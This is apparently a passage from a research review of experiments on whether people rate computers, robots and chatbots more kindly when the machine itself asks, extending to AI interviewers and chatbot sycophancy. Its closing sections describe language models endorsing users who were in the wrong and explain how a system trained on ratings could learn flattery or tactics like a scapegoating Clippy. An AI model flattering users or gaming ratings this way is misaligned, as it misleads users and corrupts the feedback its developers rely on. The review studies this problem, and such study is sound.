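Part of this argument rests on the novelty effect, the tendency to rate new technology more positively than familiar technology. Heyselaar cites research in which children initially learned more from robot tutors than from ordinary teaching, but lost the advantage after three weeks. In another study, people talked to a chatbot repeatedly over three weeks and found it less likable and believable each time.

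However, this kind of enthusiasm can't explain the same-source effect. A student excited by a new tutoring program should also rate it highly in the next room, so novelty would raise q, the private judgement, in both groups and leave the difference between them unchanged. The ratings at Stanford also weren't especially high, and they didn't fall over the following thirty years.

A better version of the explanation is that people meeting a new kind of machine have only their habits from dealing with people to rely on, and they develop different ones as they get used to it. This would affect b and could make the same-source effect disappear. It also fits the idea of mindlessness better than the evolutionary explanation does.

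The studies in the table give this version little support. None of the people in the 2002 experiment had used a PDA before, so they should have been especially polite, but they were not. In Chiasson's experiment, 62% of the children had never used a handheld computer, while nearly all had a desktop computer at home. The children's extra generosity toward the computer was 0.26 points on handheld devices and 0.64 on desktops. The difference between the two was not significant, and the effect was no larger on the newer device.

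Heyselaar points to a broader pattern, in which social responses appeared with a talking car system in 2005, a lost robot in 2016 and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa in 2020, but not with a text-based chatbot in 2003 or robots in 2021. The distinction between new and familiar technology seems inconsistent, since robots count as new in 2016 but familiar five years later, while a chatbot counts as familiar in 2003. The study cited for that chatbot used web and telephone surveys instead. Most of these experiments tested social responses other than politeness, so they provide little evidence about whether people inflate their ratings.

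The novelty explanation would be easier to test if researchers decided in advance what counts as new. They could, for instance, have the same people use a new machine for several weeks, and compare the ratings they give on that machine with the ratings they give elsewhere, at the start and end. If novelty is responsible, the gap should shrink even if people still like the machine just as much.

### Computers that share what they hear

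Heyselaar also raises the possibility that the experiment no longer separates the two conditions. Students now take for granted that computers are connected, so they may have assumed that the tutoring computer could see whatever they typed on the computer next door, and been polite on both. In the restaurant example, this would be like giving an opinion of the meal to a waiter who reports straight back to the chef.

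This explanation fits the otherwise puzzling averages, because it predicts that the rating in the next room should rise to match the rating in the other room. It also fits the spread of answers. The spread was 2.1 or 2.2 in both rooms, which is closer to the 2.0 in Stanford's polite condition than to the 2.5 in its supposedly frank one. Neither fact is strong evidence, because participants' private opinions of the lesson could also have changed.

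Including a paper form would have been the best way to tell whether people were polite on both computers or on neither. If people are polite to every connected computer, they should give lower ratings on paper than on either machine. Heyselaar left out the paper condition, which was reasonable for a replication but removed this comparison.

The earlier studies with paper forms are mixed on this point. Children in Chiasson's research rated the computer more generously on screen than on paper, and people did the same for MAX's competence. Adults in Chiasson's research showed no clear difference, and a worry about connected machines can't explain that, because the paper form wasn't connected to anything. The smartphone results also fit this explanation poorly, because people gave lower ratings on their own phones, which were presumably as connected as the Samsungs.

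A related explanation, which doesn't require people to imagine data passing between machines, is that they may now identify the tutor with the program rather than the computer it runs on. Someone who opens the same email account on a laptop and a phone doesn't think of it as two accounts. In Heyselaar's study, the questionnaire next door had the same fonts, buttons and layout as the tutor and belonged to the same session, so on this view the students were still dealing with the tutor when they answered it. The website experiment also supports this explanation, since changing the site mattered and changing the computer did not.

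The two ideas lead to different predictions. If people worry about shared data, telling them that the second computer is offline should lower their ratings. If they identify the tutor with the program, telling them this should make no difference, but a questionnaire from a visibly separate organisation should lower ratings even on the original computer. A study could include both changes and a paper form, and ask people afterwards whether they had thought the tutor would see their answers. Until someone runs such a study, the shared-cloud explanation is plausible but untested, and the null result does not prove that people have stopped being polite to computers.

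### Chatbots

Chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, would be the obvious next machines to test. Researchers at Würzburg have studied interviewer bias with smart speakers, but no same-source test with a modern chatbot appears to have been published between 2023 and 2026. In such a test, people would rate the chatbot's help either to the chatbot itself or somewhere else.

Some researchers expect that politeness would return. Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, argue that CASA should apply to chatbots because they are still emerging and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. Their experiment tested a different question, whether people expect a chatbot to understand sarcasm. They showed 327 students in German-speaking countries scenarios in which a fictional student talks to ChatGPT's voice function.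 In one, the chatbot says that the cafeteria is open, and the student finds the doors locked and replies, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria."

The chatbot in the scenario can't know about the locked doors, but participants still tended to expect it to recognise the sarcasm and respond accordingly. So people may assume a chatbot understands more than it has been told, much as they do with other people. That could make them more careful about its supposed feelings, or lead them to expect that it will see through a polite answer. The experiment didn't collect ratings of a chatbot's work, so it can't show whether people would inflate them.

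The design of chatbots gives some reason to expect a larger effect than in Heyselaar's study. Unlike the deliberately impersonal Stanford program, a chatbot commonly calls itself "I", answers what the user just said and may apologise for a mistake. But MAX, which had a human body and held a conversation, produced only one significant difference on four scales.

Each explanation of the null result implies something different about how people rate chatbots. If the Stanford effect was mostly luck, people should inflate their ratings only slightly. If novelty caused it, the inflation could be substantial now but should shrink as people get used to chatbots. If people identify a machine with its program, they may be polite anywhere inside the same app, so a company that moved its rating form to another page under the same name would not get franker answers.

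A useful test would therefore need at least three groups. One would rate the chatbot when the chatbot itself asked, another would use a separate form in the same app, and the third would give ratings at the request of an unconnected organisation. The test would also need to be much larger than most of the studies so far. Each group would need about 130 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.35 between two groups, and nearly 400 for d = 0.2.

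## Robots and survey interviewers with human features

If people are polite to machines because machines remind them of other people, a robot with a face and a voice should get kinder answers than a plain screen. The Stanford researchers deliberately left these features out of their tutoring computer. Others have since added them, using robots, photographs, recorded voices and animated faces. Survey research gives a reason to expect the opposite result, because people often tell a computer things they would hide from a human interviewer.

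### Ninety seconds with Pepper

In 2017 and 2018, researchers at the Bundeswehr University Munich tested politeness toward Pepper, a humanoid robot that can gesture and turn its head. They told 107 students, all with a military background, that the study was a trial of a new program for short conversations. In fact, a hidden operator chose Pepper's lines from a prepared set, so every student had much the same conversation. Each student sat 88 centimetres from the robot and answered questions about pets and favourite colours. Pepper also told short stories about itself, including a plan to paint the bare laboratory walls glitter-pink.

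After about 90 seconds, an examiner came back and introduced the rating. Pepper asked 36 of the students what they thought of it. For the others, the researchers took Pepper out of the room and replaced it with NAO, a different humanoid robot (36 students), or with a tablet computer (35). Each device displayed statements such as "I would like to be friends with robot 1" and read them out in a computer voice, and the students answered aloud on a five-point scale. No student changed rooms or switched from speech to paper, so the design avoids two of the main objections to the Stanford experiment.

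| Device that asked | Likability of Pepper | d, Pepper against this device | Quality of the conversation | d, Pepper against this device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pepper | 3.05 | | 4.16 | |
| NAO | 2.78 | 0.41 (−0.07 to 0.88) | 4.13 | 0.07 (−0.40 to 0.54) |
| Tablet | 3.09 | −0.06 (−0.54 to 0.41) | 4.36 | −0.38 (−0.86 to 0.10) |

None of the four differences was significant. The researchers had expected Pepper to get the kindest ratings when it asked for them itself, but the tablet got slightly higher ones on both scales.

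The tablet results make politeness a less likely explanation for the gap of 0.41 between Pepper and NAO. If students flattered Pepper to its face and told NAO the truth, they should have told the tablet the truth as well, but the ratings given to NAO stand apart from the other two sets. They are about half a standard deviation lower than those given on the tablet on both scales, a difference the researchers didn't test. Perhaps the presence of a rival robot made Pepper look worse, much as people's own phones may have done in the smartphone experiment. But the comparison between NAO and the tablet was unplanned, and the difference could easily be chance.

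The researchers had chosen the sample size to detect a medium to large effect. They later calculated that they would have needed 222 people to detect an effect of the size typical in social psychology. With about 36 people per group, a study has only about a 30% chance of detecting a true d of 0.35. The experiment rules out effects as large as those at Stanford, but students could still have been a little kinder when answering Pepper directly.

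The researchers also asked students how strongly they had sensed being with someone during the rating. On a five-point scale, the averages were 2.91 for Pepper, 2.59 for NAO and 2.33 for the tablet, and only the difference between Pepper and the tablet was significant. Students attributed little emotion or personality to any of the devices. The robots kept still while asking for ratings, which may have made them seem less alive.

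This partly failed check makes the comparison with NAO hard to interpret, but it affects the comparison with the tablet less. Students felt that Pepper was more of a presence than the tablet, yet they gave it practically the same likability ratings. The failed check also does not reconcile these ratings with Reeves and Nass's view, which was that people are polite to machines without sensing anything human in them.

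A better explanation may be that the students were already satisfied and had little reason to inflate their ratings. In the Stanford figures, the least satisfied people appeared to inflate their ratings most. The students rated the conversation above 4 out of 5 whichever device asked, which left little room for inflation. They rated likability only about 3, though, and there was no clear sign of politeness there either. The researchers suggested repeating the experiment with a robot that makes small errors or holds a more controversial conversation.

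At Stanford, nobody admitted to having thought of the programmer. In Munich, students averaged 2.54 out of 5 when asked whether they had thought of the programmer while rating, and 3.30 when asked about "the human behind the machine". Any politeness toward the people behind the robot would have raised the ratings on all three devices, so the comparison between devices would not have shown it.

### More candid with a computer

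Survey researchers had long used computers to get franker answers. *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) combined 39 experiments from 1969 to 1994 that compared a computer form with a human interviewer or a paper form. People disclosed more on the computer, with an average d of 0.33 and an interval from 0.28 to 0.39. Results varied a good deal between the studies, and leaving out six extreme ones reduced the average to 0.21.

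The effect was much larger when computers were compared with face-to-face interviews (0.62) than with paper (0.20), and larger for sensitive matters such as mental health or crime (0.35) than for other questions (0.16). Both patterns make sense if people hold back because someone might think badly of them. The comparison with paper fits poorly with the media equation. If a computer made people behave as though somebody were listening, they should have admitted less to it than to paper, but they admitted slightly more.

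More disclosure doesn't always mean more honesty, since people can exaggerate or click carelessly. *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* notes that most comparisons of this kind have no outside records to check the answers against. Weisband and Kiesler mention that early computer forms often didn't let people correct an answer, so some of the extra disclosure may have been accidental.

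The advantage of computers also shrank over the years, from 0.63 in studies published up to 1982 to significantly less in those from 1992 to 1994. Weisband and Kiesler had predicted this because they expected people to become more careful as they learned what computers could do with their answers. But the effect was no smaller among students, who presumably knew computers better than other adults did. They also suggest that the advantage may have shrunk because computer forms had come to look more like paper ones.

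### Faces, voices and personal wording

If a computer gets candid answers because no person seems to be present, adding human features might undo the benefit. Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger tested this with 3,047 web survey respondents in *Social Presence in Web Surveys*. Some saw a photograph of a male or female researcher with a greeting such as "Hi! My name is Roger Tourangeau", and others saw only the study's logo. Separately, the program either addressed people by name and repeated their earlier answers or used impersonal wording.

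The number of embarrassing admissions barely changed. Out of seven possible admissions, such as having used cocaine or not having voted, people made an average of 3.27 with the logo, 3.21 with the man's picture and 3.31 with the woman's. Personal wording made no significant difference either. A survey of this size would probably have detected a difference between the two wordings as small as 0.1 standard deviations.

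The one predicted effect was on attitudes to men and women. On a scale from 8 to 24, people gave slightly more feminist answers with the woman's picture (18.19) than with the man's (17.77), and answers with the logo fell in between. People may have been deferring to the researcher in the picture. Another possible explanation, according to Tourangeau and colleagues, is that a picture of a woman brings women to mind, which would have nothing to do with politeness.

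*Humanizing self-administered surveys* (Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger, 2003) reports two web experiments and a telephone study in which an automated system asked the questions. Each had more than 1,000 participants, and together they produced one significant effect, which was very small. *Social Presence in Online Surveys* (Schmidt-Catran and Hörstermann) found no effect on socially desirable answers when pictures of the investigators were added to a survey about sexism and gender roles.

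A moving face may matter more than a photograph. *Why do survey respondents disclose more when computers ask the questions?* describes a laboratory experiment with 235 people. Some answered a human interviewer face to face, some heard only that interviewer's recorded voice, and others saw one of two animated interviewers with the same voice. On most of the ten questions compared, people disclosed more to the voice alone than to the face-to-face interviewer or either animated one.

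The choice of those ten questions weakens the result. The researchers picked the questions on which the voice-only group had differed from the face-to-face group, usually by disclosing more. Some of those differences will have been due to chance, and where chance raised disclosure in the voice-only group, that group will tend to have disclosed more than the animated-interviewer groups too. The experiment is still a reason not to assume that every human feature is as harmless as a photograph.

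### A person or a program

Researchers can change what people believe about a machine instead of how it looks. Aharoni and Fridlund gave 40 psychology students a mock job interview over loudspeakers. Everyone heard the same man's recorded voice, distorted so that it could pass for a person or a program. The researchers told half the students that the interviewer was human and the other half that it was an intelligent computer.

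Students who believed a human was behind the interviewer smiled during 13% of their answers and filled silences during 47%, compared with 8% and 28% for the others. Their ratings of the interviewer showed no clear difference, but the study had less than a 30% chance of detecting one, so this is weak evidence that the ratings were equal. The students also gave their ratings on forms from the experimenter, and politeness should be strongest when people give ratings directly to the interviewer. Still, on these results, the label would have affected a machine that learned from smiles more than one that learned from ratings.

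In a study of 75 people, University of Reading researchers found that participants showed more joy on their faces when a live interviewer asked the questions than when a recording did. Participants also rated the live interviewer as more empathetic, which may well be accurate, since a live interviewer can react to answers.

*It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) describes a larger test, in which people talked to a virtual clinical interviewer, an animated woman on a screen who asked about sleep and mood, nodded and expressed sympathy. The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled her, and others that a colleague in another room controlled her like a puppet and could see and hear them. Whatever they were told, either a program or a hidden operator actually ran the interview.

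People who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid of the interviewer's judgement (16.5 against 18.6) and made less effort to present themselves well (56.3 against 59.8). Whether a person or a computer actually ran the interview made no difference to either score. Gratch and colleagues give an effect size of 0.75 for fear of judgement, but their test statistic implies about 0.39, close to the 0.37 for self-presentation.

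The participants also rated the system's usability, giving it 72.5 when it was labelled a computer and 68.5 when it was labelled human, a difference that fell just short of significance. Politeness might have produced the opposite result, with higher ratings for a system operated by a colleague of the researchers. Perhaps an automatic interviewer seemed more impressive. The ratings depended more on how well the system worked. People who really had a human operator gave it 73.9, while those who had the program, which made more mistakes, gave it 67.2 (d = 0.52).

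The comparison has two problems. The researchers started with 239 people and analysed 154, partly because they dropped those who didn't believe the label, and such people may have differed between the groups. Participants given the human label also learned that a stranger was watching. One participant complained about this, saying, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." So the experiment shows the effect of an audience more clearly than the effect of humanness.

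These scores came from questionnaires and didn't measure what people revealed. A journal article from the same year, led by the psychologist Gale Lucas, reported that people also disclosed more personal details when they thought the interviewer was automated. According to USC Today, people were more honest about their symptoms, even embarrassing ones, when they believed no human was watching.

*Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) then compared the virtual interviewer with forms. Twenty-four members of the Colorado National Guard who had just returned from Afghanistan reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress to the virtual interviewer than on either the official form, which goes into their military records, or an anonymous version of it. In a larger second sample, the effect only approached significance.

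Lucas and colleagues credit the interviewer's sympathetic manner, since the anonymous form was just as private. However, everyone in the first study filled in the anonymous form before the interview, so they had time to think about their symptoms. The researchers also reworded the questions slightly to fit the conversation. It is unclear why an animated face should help here when it seemed to hinder disclosure in the experiment with 235 people. One difference is that the clinical interviewer began with small talk and responded to what people said.

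### Confessing and judging

Telling a computer how well it performed is different from admitting something to it, because only the rating is a judgement of the listener. In the model from Yoon and colleagues, an admission mainly involves the speaker's wish to look good, while a rating of the listener's work also involves the wish to be kind. A person could therefore be frank with a computer about their drinking and still rate its teaching too generously.

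The two lines of research also use different baselines. Survey researchers mostly asked whether people answer a computer more frankly than they answer a person. CASA researchers ask whether people rate a machine more kindly when it collects the rating itself than when another machine or a paper form does. People could therefore be much less guarded with a robot than with a human interviewer and still rate the robot more kindly when it asks them than on paper.

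So the two findings don't contradict each other, but one has much stronger support. Dozens of experiments support candour with computers, while the evidence for kindness toward them comes from a few small experiments whose results later studies mostly failed to match. Gratch and colleagues came closest to measuring both in the same people. Believing that a human operated the system made participants more careful about their own image, but it didn't make them rate the system more kindly. They gave those ratings on a questionnaire afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have told the virtual interviewer if it had asked about itself.

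The difference matters for training. Users who hide their own habits and mistakes give a system false information about themselves, but the reward is inflated only when they judge its work too generously.

### Small courtesies toward a robot

Nientimp, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *One size fits all?*, studied whether people leave someone else a choice, a smaller courtesy than a generous rating. A participant picks one of three pens, two blue and one black, knowing that a partner will choose next. Taking a blue pen is considerate because it leaves the partner both colours. In earlier research, people did this for other people but not for robots.

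Nientimp and colleagues tested whether people become more considerate toward a robot as they get to know it. They lent 32 people a Cozmo, a small robot that plays games and displays emotions, and asked them to spend at least 20 minutes a day with it for three days. By the end, people saw Cozmo as more humanlike but were no more considerate toward it. Those who found it most humanlike at the end tended to make fewer considerate choices, though this trend narrowly missed statistical significance.

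People may also have ignored the robot's wishes because a robot has no use for a pen. On average, 180 people rated the value of the original objects at 5.8 out of 10 for a human and 1.3 for a robot. The researchers replaced these objects with things like routers and USB sticks, which people considered about equally useful to both. With the new objects, 200 new participants seemed to be as considerate toward a robot as toward a person. Describing the robot as having emotions and intentions made almost no difference.

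Careless clicking could have produced this positive result, for robots and people alike. The researchers compared choices from three objects, two of them the same colour, with choices from four objects, two of each colour. Someone who clicked at random would take the "considerate" colour two thirds of the time in the first case and half the time in the second. Even if the courtesy was real, it seems to have depended on whether the robot could use the object and not on how human the robot sounded.

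### AI interviewers

Chatbots can now conduct whole interviews, and the pattern of candour seems to hold for them too. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 5 of 15 participants said they were more comfortable or more willing to share because they didn't feel observed or evaluated, although some gave shallower answers without a human listener to keep engaged. The economist Xavier Jaravel told Fast Company Middle East that half the people his team interviewed by AI would choose an AI again, and about 15% would prefer a human. He attributed this to the AI seeming non-judgemental. In an experiment described in *Disclose with Care* (2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people on a sensitive topic, and oversharing was common. Some participants could edit their transcripts at the end, and AI help with the editing reduced the identifying information they disclosed.

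A more humanlike manner may reduce this honesty somewhat. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, cites a finding by Rhim and colleagues that more conversational chatbots drew out more personal information but slightly more socially desirable answers. Gratch and colleagues mention an earlier study in which social desirability bias grew over time among patients who talked to a virtual character and fell among those who used a text-based system. If that holds for chatbots, a study with a single short session would underestimate the bias.

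These studies are about what people say about themselves. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) also asked people what they thought of the interviewer. They analysed responses from 571 people in Germany who discussed migration with an AI by voice or text and then filled in a separate questionnaire. On average, people rated the interviewer above the midpoint for being polite, clear, motivating and impartial. Yet many said they would prefer an ordinary survey next time, especially those who had typed their answers.

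The mismatch could come from politeness, since praise takes no effort and another interview takes ten minutes. Wuttke and colleagues have a simpler explanation, that people found the interviewer pleasant but typing tiring. The ratings also leave out people who gave up partway through, who probably liked the interview less.

Of this research, *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to having people tell an AI what they think of its work. It surveyed 1,800 people in the United States. In one version of the survey, a chatbot put each person's answer into a category and asked whether the category was right. Three human coders later judged a sample of the same answers independently.

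| Topic of the answer | Categories the respondent confirmed | Categories the coders agreed with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the economy is good or bad | 96% | 91% | 5 points |
| Most important national issue | 96% | 80% | 16 points |
| Respondent's occupation | 92% | 78% | 14 points |
| Reasons for view of the economy | 96% | 67% | 29 points |
| Preferred news source | 93% | 61% | 32 points |

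Barari and colleagues attribute the difference to acquiescence, the habit of saying yes to whatever a survey suggests. Respondents also know what they meant better than a coder does, which would explain some of the extra agreement. The researchers didn't test the same confirmation request from a person or on a separate form, so the experiment can't show whether people were being polite to the chatbot or would have said yes however they were asked.

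The coders' ratings of the chatbot's work varied by 30 percentage points across topics, while the respondents' approval varied by only 4. Whatever the cause, a chatbot rewarded for each "yes" would have received almost as much reward on the topics it handled worst as on those it handled best.

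## Machines that flatter or do favours

People approved of the survey chatbot almost regardless of how well it sorted their answers, but a machine's behaviour can also affect how kindly people treat it. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues tested computers that praised users, did them favours or shared their fate.

### Praise that people knew was empty

In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people play a guessing game with a computer. Miura and Nittono's *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection* describes the procedure. The player thought of an animal, and the computer asked yes-or-no questions and then guessed. If it guessed wrong, the player typed in a new question to help it next time. In two of the three groups, the computer then praised the question. The researchers told one of these groups that the praise reflected the quality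 of their questions (sincere praise) and the other that it had nothing to do with what they typed (flattery).

Compared with players who got only generic feedback, the flattered players felt better, thought they had performed better, and rated both the interaction and the computer more favourably. Players who believed the praise was sincere responded in much the same way. Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from a computer works like flattery from a person, even when people know it is empty.

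Each group had only about 14 people, so the significant differences are probably overstated, and the similar results for flattery and sincere praise are weak evidence that the two work equally well.

Later experiments had mixed results. Johnson and Gardner (2007), in *The Media Equation and team formation*, summarise a 2004 repetition of the guessing game that they ran with Wiles. Flattery improved the mood of people with a lot of computer experience and their ratings of the computer's performance, but had no such effect on less experienced people. Johnson and Gardner suggest that experienced users pay less attention to what they are doing and so respond more mindlessly. The result is some evidence against Heyselaar's suggestion that people treat machines socially only while the technology is new, because the people most used to computers responded most. According to Miura and Nittono, however,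 even the experienced users didn't like the flattering computer any better.

Lee (2008) used a trivia game in which players knew the computer might give wrong answers. Miura and Nittono report that flattery made the computer seem more likeable and trustworthy, but didn't make players more willing to change an answer at its suggestion.

Miura and Nittono then ran two experiments in Japan. In the first, 72 students answered trivia questions while a computer praised them, disparaged them or only marked their answers. Students rated the flattering computer as friendly as the one that only marked answers (4.03 out of 7 for both), but significantly lower on traits such as responsibility and prudence (3.52 against 4.11). Some found the praise hard to believe or irritating, and the researchers suspected that students had taken it for sarcasm. One message shown after a wrong answer said it was surprising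 that this student, of all people, had missed the question.

The second experiment used the animal game again, with shorter messages that the students knew were random. The researchers analysed 50 of the 60 students, leaving out ten with extreme answers. Flattered students felt calmer than those who got no messages, but they liked the computer no better (4.61 against 4.58). They rated its performance at 3.43 out of 10, against 4.31 in the neutral group. That difference wasn't significant (d of about −0.55, interval from −1.2 to 0.1), but the result makes a large benefit from flattery unlikely.

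Both experiments ended with a request from the computer for extra work, and flattered students did not do significantly more of it. Flattery raised ratings in the original study and some later ones, but neither Lee nor Miura and Nittono found that it made people more compliant or harder-working.

Criticism had a clearer effect on liking. In the second Japanese experiment, the disparaging computer scored 3.69 for friendliness, significantly lower than either of the others. But Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf (2004), in *Criticism or Praise?*, found that people who received criticism as text thought the computer more intelligent, reported more motivation and remembered more. Their study had 134 participants, far more than Fogg and Nass's. Criticism may therefore lower a machine's ratings for friendliness and raise its ratings for intelligence, so the behaviour that earns the most reward could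 depend on which quality people are asked to rate.

### Returning a favour

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, measured how much work people did for a computer instead of their opinions of it. They gave 76 people two tasks that seemed unrelated. In the first, a computer appeared to search the web for information they needed, and returned either very useful or mediocre results. In the second, a computer asked them to help build a colour palette that matched human vision by comparing colours on the screen for as long as they liked. Half did this on the computer that had run the search, and half on an identical one.

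Among people who had received useful results, those who stayed with the same computer made 11.0 comparisons on average, while those who moved to another made 5.9. Those who stayed worked for 104 seconds rather than 60 and said they felt happier. Both groups took roughly ten seconds per comparison, so the favour made people work longer at about the same pace.

Fogg and Nass also report that people who stayed did better work, since they got 4.47 comparisons right and the others got 3.19. But people who attempt more comparisons will usually get more right. If the score covers every comparison completed, those who stayed got a smaller share right, about 41% against 54% for the others.

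After mediocre results, people who stayed with the same computer did worse work than those who switched to another. Fogg and Nass call this retaliation. This finding also answers the objection that changing computers simply makes people less willing to work. If that were the whole explanation, staying should have helped after mediocre results as well as after good ones.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the printed test statistics look wrong, so the averages are safer to rely on than the tests. The t-value for the number of comparisons is 14.60, which would mean a d of 4.7 and almost no overlap between the groups. The printed values fit the stated significance levels better if most of them are really F-values, which are the squares of t-values when two groups are compared. In that case d would be about 1.2, which is still very large.

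In a later version of the experiment in Japan, people also returned the favour to a second computer of the same brand, but not to one of a different brand. As in the website experiment, people apparently treated something other than the physical machine as the "same source".

In the reciprocity experiment, people put in more effort and were in a better mood when the computer had helped them, but the experiment didn't measure whether they rated it too generously. Still, if people who have just received help are also more willing to fill in a rating form, satisfied users will supply more of the training data than disappointed ones, even if everyone answers honestly.

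### Sharing a grade with the computer

In the third experiment, reported in *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996), 56 students ranked 12 items, such as a flashlight and a bottle of salt tablets, by their usefulness for surviving in a desert. A computer then offered its own ranking and reasons, and the students could revise theirs. The computer's ranking was always a fixed rearrangement of the student's, so everyone faced the same amount of disagreement.

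The researchers told half the students that they and the computer would receive the same evaluation, and told the other half that only their own work counted. Separately, they described half the students as members of a "blue team" with a "blue computer", and the rest as individuals working with a green one.

Students who shared an evaluation with the computer rated its information higher (the test statistic implies a d of about 0.8), found it friendlier, and moved their final rankings closer to the computer's (d of about 0.9). The team label made no difference to any measure. Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024) nevertheless cite the experiment in *Talking body* as showing that people viewed a computer more positively when researchers labelled it a teammate.

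Being evaluated together with the computer raised both the students' ratings and the computer's influence on them. Courtesy isn't the only possible reason, because a student whose grade depends on the computer has a practical motive to take its advice seriously. Nass and colleagues did not measure effort. The students' rankings also moved, which suggests that they really thought better of the information. The computer behaved identically in all conditions, and only the researchers' instructions varied. A machine could try to produce the same effect by telling users that they would succeed or fail together.

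Johnson and Gardner argued that the label had failed because there was no rival team. They tested 60 Australian students in red and blue teams, with teammates in the room. In one condition, the computers also belonged to the team. They collected ratings on paper so that politeness toward the computer would not affect the results. Across the whole sample, team membership had no significant effect.

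Among the 28 students with more computer experience, those teamed with a computer rated its information lower and followed its advice less. Each condition had only about nine of these students, so this reversal needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The experiment also didn't repeat the shared evaluation, which had worked in the original study.

Johnson and Gardner count the reversal as support for the media equation, because people can judge a disappointing member of their own group more harshly than an outsider. But if kinder and harsher ratings both count as support, the theory can't predict whether a team label will raise or lower a machine's reward.

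### Chatbots that take the user's side

Much larger experiments now exist for chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users or flatter them too much. They first gave 11 models posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. On 2,000 posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the writer's actions 51% of the time on average.

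They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Two of the experiments had appeared in a 2025 version by Cheng and colleagues. In the first two experiments, participants imagined being in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much higher participants' answers were, on seven-point scales, when the reply took their side.

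| Experiment | People | Quality of the reply (95% interval) | Would use it again | Belief that they were in the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.83 | +2.07 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.96 | +1.55 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) | +0.61 | +1.03 |

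For the live chat, the difference in quality ratings corresponds to a d of about 0.33, which is far smaller than the effects in the Stanford studies but much better established. About 59% of the time, a random person who had talked to the agreeable chatbot would give a higher rating than a random person who had talked to the disapproving one.

A warm, humanlike tone made no significant difference to rated quality, but the endorsement raised it. People rated the same reply 0.64 points higher when told that a person had written it than when told that an AI had, but the label didn't change how far the reply swayed their view of the conflict.

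None of these experiments had a neutral condition, partly because people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. The gap could come from a bonus for agreement, a penalty for disapproval, or both. Miura and Nittono's second experiment, which did have a neutral group, points toward a penalty, since criticism lowered liking and praise didn't raise it. In either case, a learner choosing between agreement and disapproval would have the same incentive to agree.

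### Pleasure or a returned compliment

Flattery can raise the private judgement q, and it can also prompt a polite compliment in return, which raises b. To separate the two, q can be split into v, the judgement the person would have reached without the flattery, and p, the part that comes from being pleased or persuaded:

r = q + b = v + p + b

Having someone else collect the ratings should reduce the effect of politeness but not the effect of pleasure, so the cleanest test would vary both whether the machine flatters and whether it collects the ratings itself. The cause would be politeness if flattery raised ratings only when the flattering machine asked for them, and pleasure if flattery raised them equally on a separate form.

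The reciprocity experiment used the same design, but with help in place of flattery and effort in place of ratings. Participants did more work for the computer that had helped them than for an identical one. Both groups should have been about equally grateful for the useful results, so a good mood carried over from the search can't explain the difference. Of the three Stanford experiments, this one provides the best evidence for something like a returned favour.

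The flattery experiment varied the praise but not who collected the ratings, so its ratings of the computer could contain both p and b. The flattered players also thought they had done better, which suggests real pleasure, because rating one's own performance highly is not a courtesy to the computer. Johnson and Gardner similarly report that experienced users tended to believe the flattery.

Most of the effect with the chatbots is probably p. People gave their ratings to the researchers and not to the chatbot, so they had less reason to be polite to it. They also adopted its view of the conflict. When participants in the imagined conflicts wrote to the other person involved, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one. Someone who was only being polite to a chatbot would have no reason to write a less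 apologetic letter to someone else.

The human label is harder to interpret because people may have been kinder to what they believed was a person, which would raise b, or may have sincerely expected better advice from one, which would raise p.

### Why a learner can exploit it

For a learner choosing between two replies, A and B, what counts is the difference in reward:

r_A − r_B = (q_A − q_B) + (b_A − b_B)

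Suppose a frank reply deserves a 6 and a flattering one a 5. If users politely add one point to both replies, the rewards are 7 and 6, and the learner still does better by being frank. But if users add nothing to the frank reply and 1.5 points to the flattering one, the rewards are 6 and 6.5, and the learner does better by flattering. Users' pleasure, p, gives the learner the same incentive, because it is also larger for the flattering reply.

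Agreement may raise each rating only slightly, but if it does so consistently, the effect remains over many thousands of ratings, while differences between individual users largely average out. Each participant in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues saw only one kind of reply, so it is unclear how raters would respond to two replies side by side. They might notice the flattery and mark it down, or they might prefer the reply that takes their side.

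The Japanese students marked down a computer whose praise they found unconvincing, so a system trained on their ratings would have learned to avoid unconvincing praise. By contrast, participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and agreement swayed people more when they thought its source was objective. Ratings could therefore favour flattery that passes for impartial advice, which is harder for users and developers to notice than crude compliments. Since tone made little difference to rated quality, instructing a chatbot to sound less friendly would probably not remove the incentive to flatter.

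Other behaviour can also raise ratings without improving the work. In *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, Nass and Yen describe a redesign of Clippy, Microsoft's animated office assistant. When a user clicked "no" to say that a suggestion hadn't helped, the new Clippy said it was angry and proposed complaining to Microsoft. Nass had looked for tactics that unpopular people use to make friends, and chose scapegoating, which does nothing to improve the suggestions. A person designed this tactic, but a system trained on ratings could find a similar one by trial and error.

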